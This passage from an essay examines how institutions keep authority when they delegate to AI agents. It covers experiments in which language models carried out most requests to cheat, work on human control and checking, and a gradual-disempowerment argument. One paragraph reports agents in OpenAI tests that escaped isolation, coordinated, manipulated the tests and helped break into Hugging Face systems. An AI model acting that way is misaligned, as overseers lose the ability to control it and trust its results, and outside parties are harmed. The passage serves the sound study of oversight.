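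Employees can also refuse instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people write instructions for reporting die rolls on their behalf, with higher numbers earning more money. Other people and four language models then did the reporting. A second experiment used a game in which participants could cheat on a tax that went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 95% of outright requests to cheat in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. People carried out only about 25% to 40%, even though they earned more by obeying.

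The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, also reduced cheating considerably. But the institution has to think of the ban beforehand. If a manager gives 100 dishonest instructions, staff who behave like these participants will refuse at least 60 of them, even without a written rule. A firm that replaces those staff with agents loses this check, and may not notice until a manager gives a dishonest instruction.

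### Keeping authority over purposes

If an institution can decide by choosing a method, it may be able to delegate nearly everything except the choice of what its agents are for. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of this view. It defines an "anchor" as any point where outside information or a human-authorised standard enters an autonomous system.

An agent needs anchors because its own records can't always show whether it is still pursuing the right goal. Li and colleagues give the example of a reference in a paper's bibliography, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists. A second checker who reads only the citing paper can't tell either, so somebody has to search the literature. Similarly, the university research office's agent could keep a tidy log of 60 applications it judged ineligible while misreading the eligibility rule in every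 one.

Li and colleagues also propose a formula for how often to check. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance of L correct steps in a row is p to the power of L. An institution that wants this chance to be at least τ (tau) can let the agent take at most ln τ / ln p steps between checks, rounded down:

| Chance that each step is right | Steps between checks for a 50% chance of no error | Steps between checks for a 90% chance of no error |
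|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 |

The formula doesn't show that checking along the way is better than checking at the end. In Li and colleagues' example of a 100-step task, each check corrects at least 99% of the errors present. The risk that at least one of eight checks leaves an error is up to 3.8%, compared with about 1% for a single check at the end. Checking along the way is useful mainly when some steps are irreversible or errors become harder to fix later, and the paper leaves open whether the benefit justifies the extra checking.

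As agents improve, checks can become rarer, and software can do many of them. Li and colleagues think an agent needs almost no checks while it does work such as proof checking, where software can verify every result. But they want people to keep the authority to set and revise goals such as research agendas, curricula and public policies. AI would advise on these choices, which would in effect be reserved decisions.

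However, Li and colleagues consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, so it isn't surprising that they conclude people have to supply those purposes. This is a good reason for an institution to keep authority over purposes, but it doesn't show that the institution will succeed in keeping it. Li and colleagues say it is an open question whether an authorised change of goal still takes effect once a system is running.

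Törnberg similarly wants people to decide on priorities and acceptable risks and let agents choose the means. For example, a research funder could stop choosing between projects and instead announce a goal, let agents pursue competing approaches, and reward progress that others have independently confirmed. Törnberg warns that agents might then pursue whatever is easiest to measure.

Törnberg opens with a case in which people set the purpose but the agents developed shared objectives of their own. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate the tests. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about how the tests worked. Törnberg concludes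 that institutions need better rules for how agents work together, but has not yet shown by experiment which rules work.

Setting only the purpose can also make people less honest. In another of their studies, Köbis and colleagues had 597 people either report ten die rolls themselves or delegate the reporting to a simple program. Those who delegated did so in one of three ways:

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
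|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People who used the dial had full authority over the program's purpose. They could make it cheat without spelling out how, which seems to have made cheating easier. The 15% figure rests on a somewhat harsh standard, because the researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But a second study with 801 people gave very similar results.

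How vague the instructions are may matter more than whether a machine receives them. When people wrote instructions for the die game in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people choosing someone to give away money for them tended to pick the person who would give the least. A manager who tells a sales agent to "raise revenue" has set a purpose, but the institution should also require the manager to say which methods are forbidden.

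### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define what it takes for people's purposes to govern an autonomous system's actions. Much of this work began with weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

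A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, and would behave differently if either changed. A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies did not meet this condition. It did very well, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The research office can test its agent for the same fault. Suppose the committee decides to favour researchers at the start of their careers, who make up a third of the 240 applicants. The office can have the agent rank the same applications under the old purpose and the new one. If the top 20 barely changes, the agent is probably ranking by something other than the stated purpose, such as the length of publication lists.

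The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. This person doesn't have to be in control when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it, having chosen to drink. Likewise, a head of office who understood an agent's weaknesses and let it run unattended can be responsible for a refusal that nobody reviewed. If nobody understood those weaknesses, naming someone responsible afterwards doesn't meet the condition.

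Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can have meaningful control over a highly autonomous system. They also argue that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has very little control, despite being in the loop. If they are right, giving agents more autonomy doesn't by itself detach an institution from its decisions.

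But the people who control an agent may not belong to the institution that uses it. On their account, a system can satisfy the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers, even if it doesn't always respond to its users' reasons. A university could therefore buy an agent that is under meaningful human control, but mostly the supplier's control. To avoid detachment, the university needs an agent that responds to the university's reasons and someone on its staff who understands the agent.

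Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons don't always favour a single option, and argues that this makes both conditions harder to meet. In the farming trial, an agent that favoured yield per hectare and one that favoured yield per unit of cost both had good reasons. Each could pass a test of tracking while making a choice that belonged to the board.

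### When the agent decides what the instructions mean

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that human intentions can't explain what some agents do in the way that defenders of human control expect. The paper is about agents that combine battlefield data and help to identify targets. Such an agent decides when to collect more evidence and when to ask a person. It interprets its orders, divides them into smaller goals and reprioritizes those goals as events unfold. Its memory of earlier events also affects how it interprets new ones. Davidovic thinks that by the time a strike happens, neither the commander's intention nor the developer's can adequately explain it.

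The paper's minimum standard is that human judgment must help explain an outcome. A human decision at the end may not be enough to meet it. Davidovic imagines a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene of a murder and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. People would explain the mistake by what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor made the final decision.

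This is a convincing argument against relying on a final signature, but a weaker one for treating agents as special, because the officer and the prosecutor are both people and the state often makes this kind of mistake. However, investigators can ask the officer why the video was missing and discipline the officer for it. If an agent left it out, they may not be able to trace the omission to any person, unless someone had decided what kinds of evidence the agent could leave out.

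Davidovic argues that people could supervise such agents in real time only with the help of other agents, because there is too much to follow. That seems right for a battlefield, where minutes matter and nobody can reverse a death. It is less convincing for the research office, where anyone who doubts a refusal can open the original application and still correct the mistake a week later.

Interpretation is a serious problem in an office too. If the committee tells the agent to favour "young researchers", the agent has to decide whether that means people under 35 or people within seven years of their doctorate. Suppose 50 of the 240 applicants meet the first definition and 80 meet the second. The agent's choice of definition then decides who has a realistic chance, even though the committee set the purpose.

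Defenders of authority over purposes can reply that the committee should have the agent list its interpretations for approval. Reviewing ten of them takes a few minutes, far less time than reading all the applications. The best answer is that the agent also decides which interpretations to list. The committee can find the missing ones only by reading some applications itself, so people who want to keep control of the purpose can't leave all the individual cases to the agent.

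### Gradual disempowerment

An institution could do all of this well and still lose to competitors that don't try. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competitive pressures like this could make people lose their influence over whole societies, even if no agent rebels and AI improves only gradually.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep their support, whatever its leaders would prefer. If AI does the work, the systems depend less on people. Deliberate influence weakens too, because a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

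Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on close human oversight will probably be slower than one that doesn't. As companies earn more from AI, they can spend more on shaping laws and public opinion in favour of AI, so people who lose economic influence also lose political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be permanent.

A single institution may keep formal authority over its purposes but have little real choice about them. Suppose a university takes six weeks to consider each applicant carefully, while its rivals let agents reply in a day. Its board can reaffirm the value of careful human judgment every year, but if the best applicants keep accepting faster offers, it will eventually have to choose between that purpose and its student numbers.

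Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose influence usually notice and organise, and they may react before the harm arrives, as customers do when they rush to withdraw money from a bank they expect to fail. Klarna's decision to recruit people for customer service again is a small example of pressure against automation.

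Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would coordinate to stop gradual disempowerment. They reply that pressure in one system spreads to the others, so if people try to use the state to protect their economic power, companies will use their own growing wealth to influence the state. Jedlička gives good reasons to think that the future is less predictable than the scenario implies, but does not show that the opposition would win. Gradual disempowerment is a plausible risk, but its probability will remain unknown until someone measures how strong these opposing pressures are.

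### Applying the four tests

If giving agents more autonomy detaches an institution from its decisions, institutions that do so should do worse on the four tests of purpose, reasons, change and answerability. Three arrangements show why this need not happen.

- **Travel claims:** an agent pays claims of up to $300 under the department's written rules, and nobody approves individual payments.
- **Research grants:** an agent that learned from past winners gives each application a score that nobody can explain, and a committee approves every award.
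- **Purchasing:** a company's agents make binding deals without approval, as the agents did in Anthropic's Project Deal.

| Test | Travel claims | Research grants | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: does someone set the aim? | Yes, the department wrote the rules | No, the agent favours whatever won before | Yes, managers say what to buy and what to pay |
| Reasons: can someone judge them? | Yes, an officer can compare receipts with the rules | No, the committee sees only scores | Yes, buyers can compare deals with market prices |
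| Change: can someone alter the outcome? | Yes, the office can recover a wrong payment | Yes, the office can reopen a case on appeal | No, each deal binds the company at once |
| Answerability: does someone answer for it? | Yes, the department manager | Yes, the head of the office | Yes, the purchasing manager |

Of the three, only the grants committee has people approve every decision, and it fails the most tests. It could pass them by writing its own criteria and requiring the agent to give reasons that the committee can check against the applications. Neither change would make the agent less autonomous. The purchasing department does have to limit its agents slightly, for example by having them negotiate a one-day period in which the company can cancel.

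All three arrangements pass the answerability test, partly because the law usually holds an institution responsible for what its agents do. Complete detachment requires failing all four tests, so it should be rare.

An institution can also become more detached from its decisions while an agent's autonomy stays the same. If the finance officer who understands the travel rules leaves and nobody else learns them, the department can no longer judge the agent's reasons, even though the agent still pays the same kinds of claims under the same $300 limit.
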